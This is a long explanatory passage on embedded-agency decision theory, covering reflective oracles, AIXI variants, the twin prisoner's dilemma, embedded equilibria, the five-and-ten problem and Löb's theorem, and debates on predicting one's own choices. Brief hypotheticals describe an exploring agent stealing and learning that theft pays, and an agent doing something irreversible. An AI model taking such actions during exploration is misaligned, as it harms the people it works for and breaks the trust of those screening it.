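No computer can implement a reflective oracle. An algorithm can approximate some of them with answers that eventually stop changing, but it doesn't indicate when they have stopped. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that several independent agents all consult the same oracle, though they consider a shared oracle sensible when one agent predicts itself. Even then, the oracle only guarantees that the agent learns to predict what it does, so the agent still lacks evidence about what it would do in the water.

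### Joint and separate models with an oracle

Wyeth builds self-reflective AIXI with the oracle, again using a single joint mixture over actions and percepts. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises only over its next action. It updates the whole mixture on that action before predicting what follows, so its actions can be evidence about the world as well as about itself.

Wyeth observes that this joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures are equal up to a constant factor. A program that uses Self-AIXI's policy mixture to predict actions and its environment mixture to predict percepts is one of the joint mixture's hypotheses, so the joint mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the product gives it. Conversely, the oracle makes it possible to split the joint mixture into its percept predictions, which form a hypothesis in the environment mixture,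 and its action predictions, which form a hypothesis in the policy mixture. If those two hypotheses have starting weights of 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), the product gives every history at least 2^(−50) of the probability that the joint mixture gives it.

The factor of 2^50 applies to the whole history, not to each step. Over an unlimited lifetime, the separate mixtures can therefore fall behind the joint one by at most 50 bits in total, equivalent to the surprise of fifty coin flips. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them is mainly one of inductive bias, meaning what the agent assumes at the start. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is separate from its world. Without an oracle, the joint mixture has no such guarantee.

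The two agents can still behave differently despite the constant. A fifty-bit difference can determine many early choices, including whether an agent treats its own action as evidence of what similar agents will do. The result also limits the difference only for whole histories. If both mixtures assign a very low probability to a history in which the agent jumps, they can still give completely different predictions about what would happen after the jump.

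### A theorem about self-trust, and the gap in its proof

If an agent plans only one step ahead, the most natural way to get it off the island is to make it trust itself from the start. Wyeth tried to prove that this is enough when the true environment is deterministic. The claim is that self-reflective AIXI will behave as close to optimally as one likes if it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ, for small enough δ, to the hypothesis that it is in that environment and will keep following its own rule. An agent that makes the best choice at each step, and expects to go on doing so, would then need no long-range plan.

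If δ is zero, the agent expects its next action to be the best one given its later behaviour, and it expects the same of every later action. Its values therefore satisfy the same equation as AIXI's, with a "max" at every step.

Wyeth has since added a note to the theorem saying that it is "currently broken". The proof replaces the agent's later choices with "max" operations even when δ is above zero. That step is invalid because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't take.

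This can happen on the island. Suppose the agent gives 99% weight to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule and 1% to the hypothesis that it is someone who jumps and then sinks, and suppose its rule is to stay. To value a jump, it updates on having jumped. The first hypothesis gives a jump zero probability, so all the weight moves to the second. The jump now looks worth −100, so the agent stays, and its belief that it follows its rule is self-consistent. Raising 99% to 99.9999% changes nothing, because updating on a jump eliminates the first hypothesis whatever its weight.

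This calculation shows why a high degree of self-trust may not help with an action the agent is sure it won't take. It doesn't settle whether the theorem is false, because it uses only two hypotheses, while Wyeth's mixture contains every program that can consult the oracle, including some that jump and swim.

Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. No repair appears to have been published. The counterexample from Meulemans and colleagues also applies to agents with a joint model and an oracle, so these agents need some further condition. It doesn't refute the self-trust theorem, which requires the agent to be confident that it follows its own rule, because the agent in the counterexample is confident that it always goes "up". Even a repaired theorem would require the designer to give one hypothesis a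 large weight by hand, which Wyeth finds clumsy.

### Environments that react to hypothetical behaviour

On the island, what the agent would do in the water doesn't affect anything it experiences. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-Reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) studies environments where such hypothetical behaviour does matter. An ordinary environment responds only to the actions the agent has taken, but an extended environment can also run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened and respond to what the copy does.

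For example, an extended environment can reward the agent whenever it acts as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. An agent that learns from reward in the usual way has trouble here, because each reward tends to change its behaviour and so leads to a penalty. To do well, it needs to consider how it would have acted without those rewards.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent can do well across many extended environments only if it reflects on its own behaviour. They therefore propose measuring self-reflection by an agent's weighted average score over all suitably well-behaved extended environments. A high score in a single environment is weak evidence of self-reflection, because for any one fixed agent, an extended environment behaves like some ordinary environment. The agent might have learned the right responses by trial and error, or it might happen to suit that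 environment. The average also depends on how the designer weights the environments.

Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI can behave differently in an extended version of sink or swim. Before the agent moves, the environment places a copy of it in the water and gives the agent on the shore 10 points if the copy swims or −100 if it sinks. Self-AIXI's copy swims, so Self-AIXI receives 10 points. But a percept never directly changes the weights of its self-model, so if it wasn't confident enough before the reward that it would swim, it may still stay ashore. Self-reflective AIXI has a single mixture, which can include the hypothesis that the reward depends on what it would do in the water. If it gives that hypothesis enough weight, the 10 points are evidence that it would swim, and it can jump.

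## The twin prisoner's dilemma, where an action is evidence about others

In the extended version of sink or swim, the environment ran a copy of the agent and paid the agent for what the copy did. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copy is another player. Two agents that run the same program sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. The table shows how many points the agent gets:

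| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the twin makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. An evidential reasoner conditions on its own move, so it expects

Cooperate: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

Defect: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 71%). For an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1.

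A causal reasoner treats its move as an intervention, so the twin cooperates with some probability p that doesn't depend on that move:

Cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Defect: 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p. Since q doesn't appear in this difference, a causal reasoner defects at any level of correlation, even against a perfect copy. Both twins then get 1 point instead of 3.

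Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the game is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In LessWrong's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets $1,000 for defecting, plus $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates. The other player's cooperation corresponds to the million in Newcomb's closed box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. An evidential reasoner cooperates once the probability that both players make the same choice is just over 50%.

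### Can the twin's move be held fixed?

The argument for defecting is that it earns more whatever the twin does. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, shows how this kind of argument can go wrong. A student reasons that she shouldn't study, because not studying is more fun whether or not she passes her exam. She overlooks that studying affects whether she passes, and the argument works only if the possible states, here passing and not passing, are independent of her acts. The twin's move is causally independent of the agent's but correlated with it, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether causal independence is enough.

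*Egan and Agents* proposes a test for when evidential reasoning misleads. The test holds fixed a feature that affects the outcome and is correlated with the action but causally independent of it. With the twin's move held fixed, defecting gains 2 points if the twin cooperates and 1 if it defects, so by this test the evidential reasoner is misled.

But if the twin is an exact copy, two of the four outcomes in the table can't occur, and the test compares each possible outcome with an impossible one. An entry on the Alignment Forum compares the twins to two calculators. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 4 for 2 + 2, the other must too. Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in the other half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever he does. He calls his influence over the double "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done.

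Lewis thought that defecting was rational. He later charged that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, or choosing an action for what it would reveal instead of what it would cause. *EDT and the Ostrich* accepts the charge but denies that Newcomb's problem proves it, because other theories also recommend taking one box. Under functional decision theory, for example, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a calculation that both twins carry out, so someone can reject evidential decision theory and still cooperate with a twin.

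Evidential decision theorists often reply by asking "Why ain'cha rich?", a question that the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University* also alludes to. If many pairs of twins play, each cooperator gets 3 points and each defector gets 1. A causal decision theorist can answer that each cooperator gave up 2 points, since its twin was cooperating anyway. That is correct if we change one player's move and hold the other's fixed, but a program playing against its own copy can never get those 2 points.

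The two sides disagree more about choice than about belief. After cooperating, a causal reasoner with an accurate model also concludes that its twin has cooperated. It just doesn't use that inference beforehand, when it compares its options. An agent following Ortega and Braun's control rule never makes the inference. If it initially gave its twin a 50% chance of cooperating, and had no earlier rounds to learn from, it would still give 50% after cooperating itself. It would then turn down a bet on its twin's cooperation at slightly worse than even odds, although the bet was certain to win. The twin case therefore shows that an agent's own action can be sound evidence, whether or not cooperating is rational.

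### Hypotheses about whole universes

The puzzle starts from the assumption that the players are copies. Meulemans and colleagues ask how an agent could come to believe this from its own model. They focus on groups of learning agents, where each has to predict others that are predicting it. An agent whose model doesn't include itself can't represent what the others believe about it.

Each of their agent's hypotheses is therefore a whole universe λ, which gives probabilities for everything in the agent's history, including its own actions and the behaviour of any other agents it meets. The mixture of universes is a joint model of actions and percepts, so its weights change after both. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. Meulemans and colleagues say it acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in, because considering an action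 lowers the weight of universes where the agent would do something else.

The answers to the four questions are the same for this agent as for joint AIXI, and the main difference is in the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, or a similar device of their own, to ensure the agent has a grain of truth. They also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every possible history nonzero probability. Otherwise the agent couldn't condition on an action it was certain not to take.

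They give two reasons for conditioning on actions instead of intervening. Conditioning makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models), which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Neither reason shows that the update is correct. The first is based on the payoffs of forming beliefs this way. The second depends partly on how the model is trained, since Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual method gets interventional predictions from an ordinary network if a suitable expert is available.

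### Functional similarity

Suppose a universe consists of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. Meulemans and colleagues define its degree of functional similarity as

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Here w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the pair, and w(π) and w(ν) are the separate weights of the policy and the environment. If the policy carries no information about the environment, S is zero for every pair. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is how much learning one tells the agent about the other. They expect similarity to arise because agents either share an origin, like two AI systems built on one base model, or have found the same solution to similar problems.

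For a small example, suppose there are only two policies, "cooperate" and "defect", and the agent considers them equally likely. It believes that the other player is a copy with probability α, and otherwise someone who picks a policy independently. If α is 1/2, each matching pair has a weight of 3/8 and each mismatched pair 1/8, whereas without any link all four would have 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, S is about 0.58 bits for a matching pair and −1 bit for a mismatched one, with an average of 0.19 bits. The probability of a match is

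q = α + (1 − α)/2 = 3/4

This is above 5/7, so the agent cooperates, expecting 2.25 points instead of 2. It would defect if α were below 3/7. So an average similarity of a fifth of a bit is enough to change the decision.

Similarity also affects how well the agent predicts. The mixture's total prediction error in universe λ is at most −log w(λ), so the limit for a joint model is lower by S than the limit for separate models of policy and environment. In the example, the joint model's limit is 0.58 bits lower if the players match and 1 bit higher if they don't. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint model is never worse on average, but this average weights each universe by the agent's own prior, so the proof gives no guarantee for an agent that overestimates how common copies are. They also note that S measures only how strongly a prior ties policies to environments. A prior that paired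 every cooperator with a defector would also have a positive average S.

The argument for a prior that favours copies is that they are simpler to describe. Two unrelated policies of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe together, while a policy of that length and its copy take only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior, whichever programming language defines it, always ties policies to environments, with no upper limit on S. They treat this reasoning as grounds for making α large.

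That last step is less secure. The copy outweighs any particular unrelated partner of the same length by a factor of about 2^1000, but there are endless other partners, some with very short programs. Their combined weight may be as large as the copy's, depending on the programming language. Simplicity therefore gives the copy a share that doesn't shrink as the policy gets longer, but it doesn't guarantee the 3/7 needed in the small example.

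### Learning that the other player is a copy

An agent can also start with a small α and learn. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players run the same program but don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it gives the copy hypothesis a probability above 1/2.

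Each round in which the moves match favours the copy hypothesis, because an unrelated player would match only by coincidence. After a run of identical moves,

P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

where m is the prior probability that an independently chosen policy would have made those moves. Suppose α is 10%, policies that never stop defecting against a defector have 5% of the prior weight, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the rest. The probability of a copy then rises from 10% to 17%, 28%, 40% and, after the fourth round, just over 50%. Both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on.

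If α were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever. Mutual defection can never rule out an unrelated player who always defects, so the probability that the other player is a copy would approach a limit below 1/2.

The agent can learn whether the other player is a copy of itself by comparing its own past moves with the other player's. The move it is now considering is not evidence about that, but if the other player is a copy, the agent can infer from this move what the copy is about to do.

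### Equilibria for agents that condition on their actions

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption that the others' policies would stay the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium:

1. Each agent's policy maximises its expected reward when it conditions on its own actions in its own joint model.
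2. Each agent's joint model gives the correct probabilities for the histories that the agents actually produce.

If both players always cooperate, a correct model gives defection a probability of zero, so conditioning on it is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define the prediction as a limit. Suppose a model says that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, one player's defection implies that the other defects too. In the limit, defecting is worth 1 point and cooperating is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

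A different limit gives the opposite answer. If the model instead assigns probability ε to the agent defecting while the other cooperates, defecting appears to be worth 5 points. Both models correctly predict endless cooperation, so nothing that happens in the game can favour one over the other.

An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by requiring all the agents to use the same distribution over possible universes when they consider moves they never make. That distribution reflects real constraints, such as kinship between animals or a designer's decision to run the same program for every agent. The true universe must be among those it allows. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable shared distribution, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium matches.

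The convergence theorems for agents that plan without a time limit all assume a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty:

| Setting | Further condition | What play comes close to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with visible moves and known payoffs | None | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | All agents use the same joint model | Embedded equilibrium |
| Any environment, including private observations | None | Subjective embedded equilibrium in which the agents' private histories may be correlated |

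"Close" means that, for any chosen margin and any probability below 1, the agents' models are eventually within that margin of the truth about what will happen, with at least that probability. For the embedded equilibrium, the agents' behaviour itself comes close to an approximate equilibrium. The theorems don't guarantee cooperation, since in the repeated game with a small α, the agents reach an equilibrium where they defect forever.

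An agent can also learn to cooperate without merging actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent with a separate environment model that includes the hypothesis "the other player's move copies mine". It learns to cooperate under the same condition on α, though it wrongly believes that its move causes the other's. They argue that a high prior for this hypothesis is harder to justify than one for identical agents, but a program that repeats its input is also very short. The joint model has a clearer advantage in situations that neither player has met before. An agent that has learned that the other player runs a similar program can use its self-model to predict what that player will do in them.

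### When the update is sound

The inference from one's own move to the twin's has the same form as the one that misled the imitator in the prize-or-frog game:

P(s | a) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s)

In the twin game, the hidden fact s is the program that both players run. P(a | s) correctly describes how the agent chooses its move, because the agent is running s. In the box game, P(a | s) described how the expert chose, but the imitator was the one choosing. When an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, the copy always cooperates too, whereas the imitator found the prize only about half the time.

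The update is sound only if each hypothesis gives the action the probability it would have if that hypothesis were true. That probability must account for the process producing the action now, including any planning. Suppose records show that two models from the same company made the same move in 80% of past games, when both acted from trained habit. An agent that relies on this figure expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. But if the agent now calculates its move from the payoffs while its partner still acts from habit, the old correlation no longer holds, because it came from shared habits. If the partner cooperates half the time, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points and defecting earns 3.

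Conditioning on its own action seems reasonable for an agent in the twin case because the agent and its twin share the same calculation. If the agent cooperates because its calculation favours cooperating, the twin's calculation favours it too. In the kitten example, the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats but needn't affect how an agent adds up expected rewards, so conditioning seems foolish there.

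The action must also provide information about the shared process that the agent doesn't already have. Suppose two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and each draws its answer at random with the same unknown probability of cooperating. If every value of that probability is equally likely, then by the counting rule from the Pólya urn, a copy that has drawn "cooperate" should assign a 2/3 chance that the other did too. This is below the 5/7 an evidential reasoner needs to cooperate, so identical networks don't ensure enough correlation. If the copies already knew the probability, one draw would not be evidence about the other. If the software always took the most probable word and both copies received the same input, their answers would be certain to match.

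Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as an idealised counterpart to AI agents built on foundation models, because both predict actions and percepts jointly. They criticise the usual way of training foundation-model agents, in which developers treat the predictive model only as a starting point and then reinforce what worked in the past, instead of using the model's predictions of how other agents will change.

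These idealised agents resemble current systems only loosely. A language model samples its next word, while the agents search for the policy with the highest expected reward. Loss masking also removes any direct training on percepts during reinforcement learning. Meulemans and colleagues offer only proofs and worked examples, which leave open whether actual language models treat their own choices as evidence about copies of themselves.

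### Beliefs that no move tests

An agent can meet every condition of the convergence theorems and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose it plays the repeated game with the original payoffs against a simple program that always cooperates, and initially gives the copy hypothesis a probability of 60%. The agent cooperates, sees its opponent cooperate, and becomes more confident that it is facing a copy. If policies that always cooperate with a cooperator have 5% of the prior weight, its confidence approaches 97%. It earns 3 points a round but could earn 5 by defecting.

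This agent has a grain of truth because its hypotheses always included an unrelated cooperator. Its predictions of actual play become arbitrarily accurate, so its side of the game comes to satisfy both conditions of a subjective embedded equilibrium. But its belief that the other player would match a defection is a self-delusion that every round seems to confirm.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, where the agents may also be wrong about rewards, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of joint models. For example, an agent that believes any change of behaviour would be catastrophic will never change, so it never tests that belief. The same theorem holds for agents with separate environment models. We therefore learn little about the quality of some behaviour from knowing that it is a subjective equilibrium,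 unless we also know which beliefs the agents started with.

The proposed remedy is more active exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, which Meulemans and colleagues leave to future work. But ordinary random exploration only shows an agent what the other player does when the agent defects by chance, and the twin game depends on what the other player would do if the agent defected by choice. If the agent defects because of a private coin flip, its move no longer comes from the process it shares with its twin. A true copy whose own coin landed the other way would cooperate, just like a program that always cooperates.

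The test works better if the randomness is shared too. Two identical programs with the same inputs and the same random seed would explore in the same round, so a copy would defect when the agent does. The agent could then distinguish a copy from the program that always cooperates, which would still cooperate in that round.

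## The five-and-ten problem, where an agent knows what it will choose

The agents in the twin game compared their options before they knew what they would do. An agent that can read its own program may work out its choice in advance, and *Embedded Agency* shows how this can go wrong even when the choice is easy. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant chose a case where the agent knows everything about the world, so that any failure must come from how it reasons about its own action. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will get stuck on this particular choice.

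### How the agent proves that the ten is worthless

Let A be the agent's output, either 5 or 10, and let U be the payoff. The universe is a program that returns whatever the agent outputs, so U = A. The agent knows this program and its own, and it spends a long time searching for proofs about the payoff of each action. If it finds a proof that outputting 5 leads to a higher payoff than outputting 10, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

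It seems that no such proof could exist. But consider this statement:

P: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the search will reach.
2. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5, so A = 5.
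3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A is not 10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

This does not yet prove P, because it assumes that P is provable. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, removes that assumption. It states that if a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By step 5, P is then true. This shows that if L is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

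The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5, and P is true. The logic is valid, but "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true only because A is not 10, and "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000" is true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is to treat such a statement as describing what would happen if it took the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find one.

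The rule above treats the two actions unequally, since the agent takes the 10 only by default. An agent that treated them equally would accept the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and take the action that proof shows to be better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because U = A is easy to prove. But if the universe is an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the proof of the correct payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

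People can have equally absurd beliefs about actions they know they won't take. Someone sure of taking the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." That belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the agent has an absurd belief about the better one.

### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs values the 10 by conditioning on taking it:

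E[U | A = 10] = Σ u × P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the 10 is zero divided by zero. The same problem arose for the imitator that found a frog in the box an expert would never have opened. Standard Bayesian theory makes such certainty hard to avoid because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known deterministic program does with known inputs. An agent without the computing power to know every logical truth may still work out its own choice.

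A tiny probability makes the value defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, with other bad consequences. To put numbers on this, suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent that goes right loses 40 on average. Let c be the probability that the agent goes right by choice, and f the probability that it goes right because of damage. Then

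E[U | right] = (10 × c − 40 × f) / (c + f)

With f = 0.001 and c = 0, going right appears to be worth −40, so the agent goes left, which keeps c at zero. Going right looks better than going left only if c is above 0.009. An agent whose initial confidence in its own good sense is below that will never choose to go right, although going right would earn it 10.

### Four remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. Gurkenglas, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), showed how this can break the circular reasoning. Suppose the agent has a proof that the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 0, but still takes the 10 with probability ε. The proof implies an average payoff of 5 × (1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε, but the actual average is 5 × (1 − ε) + 10 × ε = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof no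 longer makes it true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

In this game, an agent that explores by picking a bill at random in 1% of rounds loses only 2.5 cents a round on average. But Garrabrant pointed out that an agent exploring in the real world will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could predict this, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

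An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent could steal while exploring and learn that stealing benefits it. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject the agent.

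Another remedy is never to assign an action a probability of exactly zero, even if the agent never explores. This prevents division by zero, but the resulting value can be arbitrary, as the cosmic ray example shows. Gurkenglas suggested making ε infinitesimal, so that the unlikely action never really happens. Garrabrant replied with a game in which the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the 10. The agent can prove that its twin makes the same choice, which gives an expected payoff of 5 + 5p. It ignores proofs about its own action, but a proof that its twin takes the 5 would give a conflicting payoff of 5 − 5p. If the agent takes the 5 whenever its proofs conflict, such a proof would lead both twins to take the 5, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that its twin does so. Gurkenglas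 answered that neither proof would exist if each twin had its own tiny chance of acting differently.

Treating the action as an intervention solves the original problem. The agent replaces its own output with 10, runs the universe program and gets 10. Garrabrant thought Gurkenglas's proposal amounted to this, because a private source of randomness that affects nothing else lets the agent set its action from outside.

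The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. In Garrabrant's example, the agent and a predictor called Omega each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the two match. Omega can predict the probability that the agent will choose heads, but not the result of the agent's random draw. Omega chooses heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that chooses heads half the time wins half its games, the best possible result. If the agent held Omega's choice of tails fixed, it would expect to win every game by always choosing tails. But Omega would then choose heads, and the agent would lose every game.

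The last remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will take some action takes a different one. If its proofs are reliable, it can therefore never prove what it will do. The spurious argument fails at step 2, because an agent that had proved P could also prove that it would take the 5, and would therefore take the 10. Garrabrant says that with enough time such an agent proves the correct payoffs for both bills. The rule can still fail if the agent's search misses some proofs. For example, the agent might never prove "I take the 5" but prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which doesn't trigger the rule but still lets the spurious argument go through.

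*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a man named Bob who avoids doing whatever other people predict he will probably do, so no accurate predictor could show him its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant note the opposite danger for an agent that goes along with predictions. If each of several predictions would come true once the agent heard it, a predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to reveal.

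The remedies differ in how far they separate action from perception:

| Remedy | Does the agent predict its choice? | Can the choice be evidence about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Yes, but never with certainty | Yes, unless a random draw made it |
| No zero probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention | It doesn't need to | No |
| Hiding the choice | No | Yes |

Only intervention restores the full separation of action from perception that AIXI and the classic chess program have from the start. Hiding the choice from the agent removes its prediction of what it will choose, but the agent can still reason that if it takes the 10, its twin will too.

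### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers think that rational people already deliberate without predicting what they will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this view against Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had distinguished two versions of it in 2002. According to the weak thesis, an agent choosing among options doesn't assign any of them a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, the agent assigns them no probabilities at all.

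The weak thesis would rule out the division by zero, but Levi's version requires only that the agent regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's firm beliefs don't exclude it. A serious possibility can still have probability zero, as when a fair coin tossed forever lands heads every time. Levi also accepts the strong thesis.

One argument for the strong thesis is that such probabilities have no use. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes a 1977 paper by Wolfgang Spohn, who observes that people choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may". Spohn adds that bets can't reveal these probabilities. We can see why by letting the agent with the two bills bet on taking the 5:

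- A bet costs $1 and pays $2 if the agent takes the 5. Accepting it and taking the 5 leaves the agent with $6. It does better to refuse the bet and take the 10.
- A bet costs $10 and pays $20 if the agent takes the 5. Accepting it and taking the 5 leaves the agent with $15, so it accepts.

The odds are the same in both cases, but the agent's answer depends on how much it can gain, so the answer doesn't measure the probability the agent assigned to taking the 5.

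Levi's betting argument goes further. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if it takes the 10. The agent can now take either bill with or without the bet. At any price below $1, it does best by buying the bet and taking the 10, so its fair price for the bet is $1. If probabilities are fair betting rates, the agent must be certain that it will take the 10. But by the weak thesis, an act that the agent is certain it won't perform isn't one of its options. Taking the 10 is then its only option, so there is nothing for a principle of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

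Rabinowicz objected that someone willing to buy the bet and take the 10 together may not be willing to buy the bet on its own. If the agent doubts that it will take the 10, it may not want to pay nearly $1 for a chance to win $1. Levi answered that an agent with this doubt is treating the act as outside its control, so it is no longer deliberating about whether to take the 10.

Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting rates because a bet can change the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. He also denies that certainty removes an option. Someone who is certain that they will order the red wine can still order the white. An agent may also be certain that it will choose rationally without having worked out which choice is rational.

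Hájek adds that if an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices, it can't assign them to some other events either. If it believes that its twin will do whatever it does, a probability for the twin's move would also be a probability for its own, so the strong thesis rules out both. He also cites models by Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by revising the probabilities of its own choices. The agent calculates each option's expected utility, raises the probability of options that do better than its current mixture, and repeats until the probabilities settle.

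Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, takes a middle position. He argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency but play no part in justifying an act. As *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes him, act probabilities "wash out" because an act's expected utility depends only on what would follow from it. The cosmic ray example shows a limit to this claim for agents that condition on their actions. The overall probability of going right cancels, but the expected utility of going right still depends on how likely the agent is to do so by choice relative to how likely it is to do so because of damage. The agent's estimate of how likely it is to choose to go right therefore affects whether it should.

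In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because their beliefs are so closely tied to what causes the acts. This freedom doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because the belief "I will take the 5" is as reliably self-fulfilling as the belief "I will take the 10".

### What remains of the claim

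Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think much of the dispute is about what words mean. If a stored record of an old estimate counts as a probability, an agent can obviously keep one while it deliberates. They also think Hájek worries too much about gaps in an agent's probabilities. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its tiles are turning, and a detective has no settled opinion while working through new evidence. They see deliberation as another kind of updating, which produces similar gaps.

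Liu and Price want to save a core idea that philosophers call transparency. Normally, when I ask myself whether I believe something, I consider whether it is true, not what my behaviour suggests about my beliefs. In the same way, I answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. While he is deciding, the second question just repeats the first. A phone in his pocket might predict his order, but they don't count it as part of the agent because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision.

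*Deliberation and Prediction* (Vavova, 2016) gives a practical reason to keep part of the claim. Suppose one runner is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another always keeps such resolutions but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her chance of giving up like a lottery result, because giving up is under her control. She should still use her record to plan, for example by finding people to support her.

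In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that someone can be certain what they will decide and still make the decision. We use evidence to predict whether we will do something, and reasons for and against it to decide whether to do it. Suppose a close friend is sure that I will adopt a child, and I trust her judgement completely. I can be certain that I will decide to adopt before I have decided, and I needn't set that certainty aside while I think about whether to adopt.

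Hieronymi distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether a person can influence it. Someone with a 30% genetic risk of a fatal illness may be unable to change that risk by any decision, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain, but it still depends on the decision. In her view, the problem arises when someone predicts they will do one thing but has better reason to do another, as when a chronic procrastinator expects not to finish a review that he ought to write.

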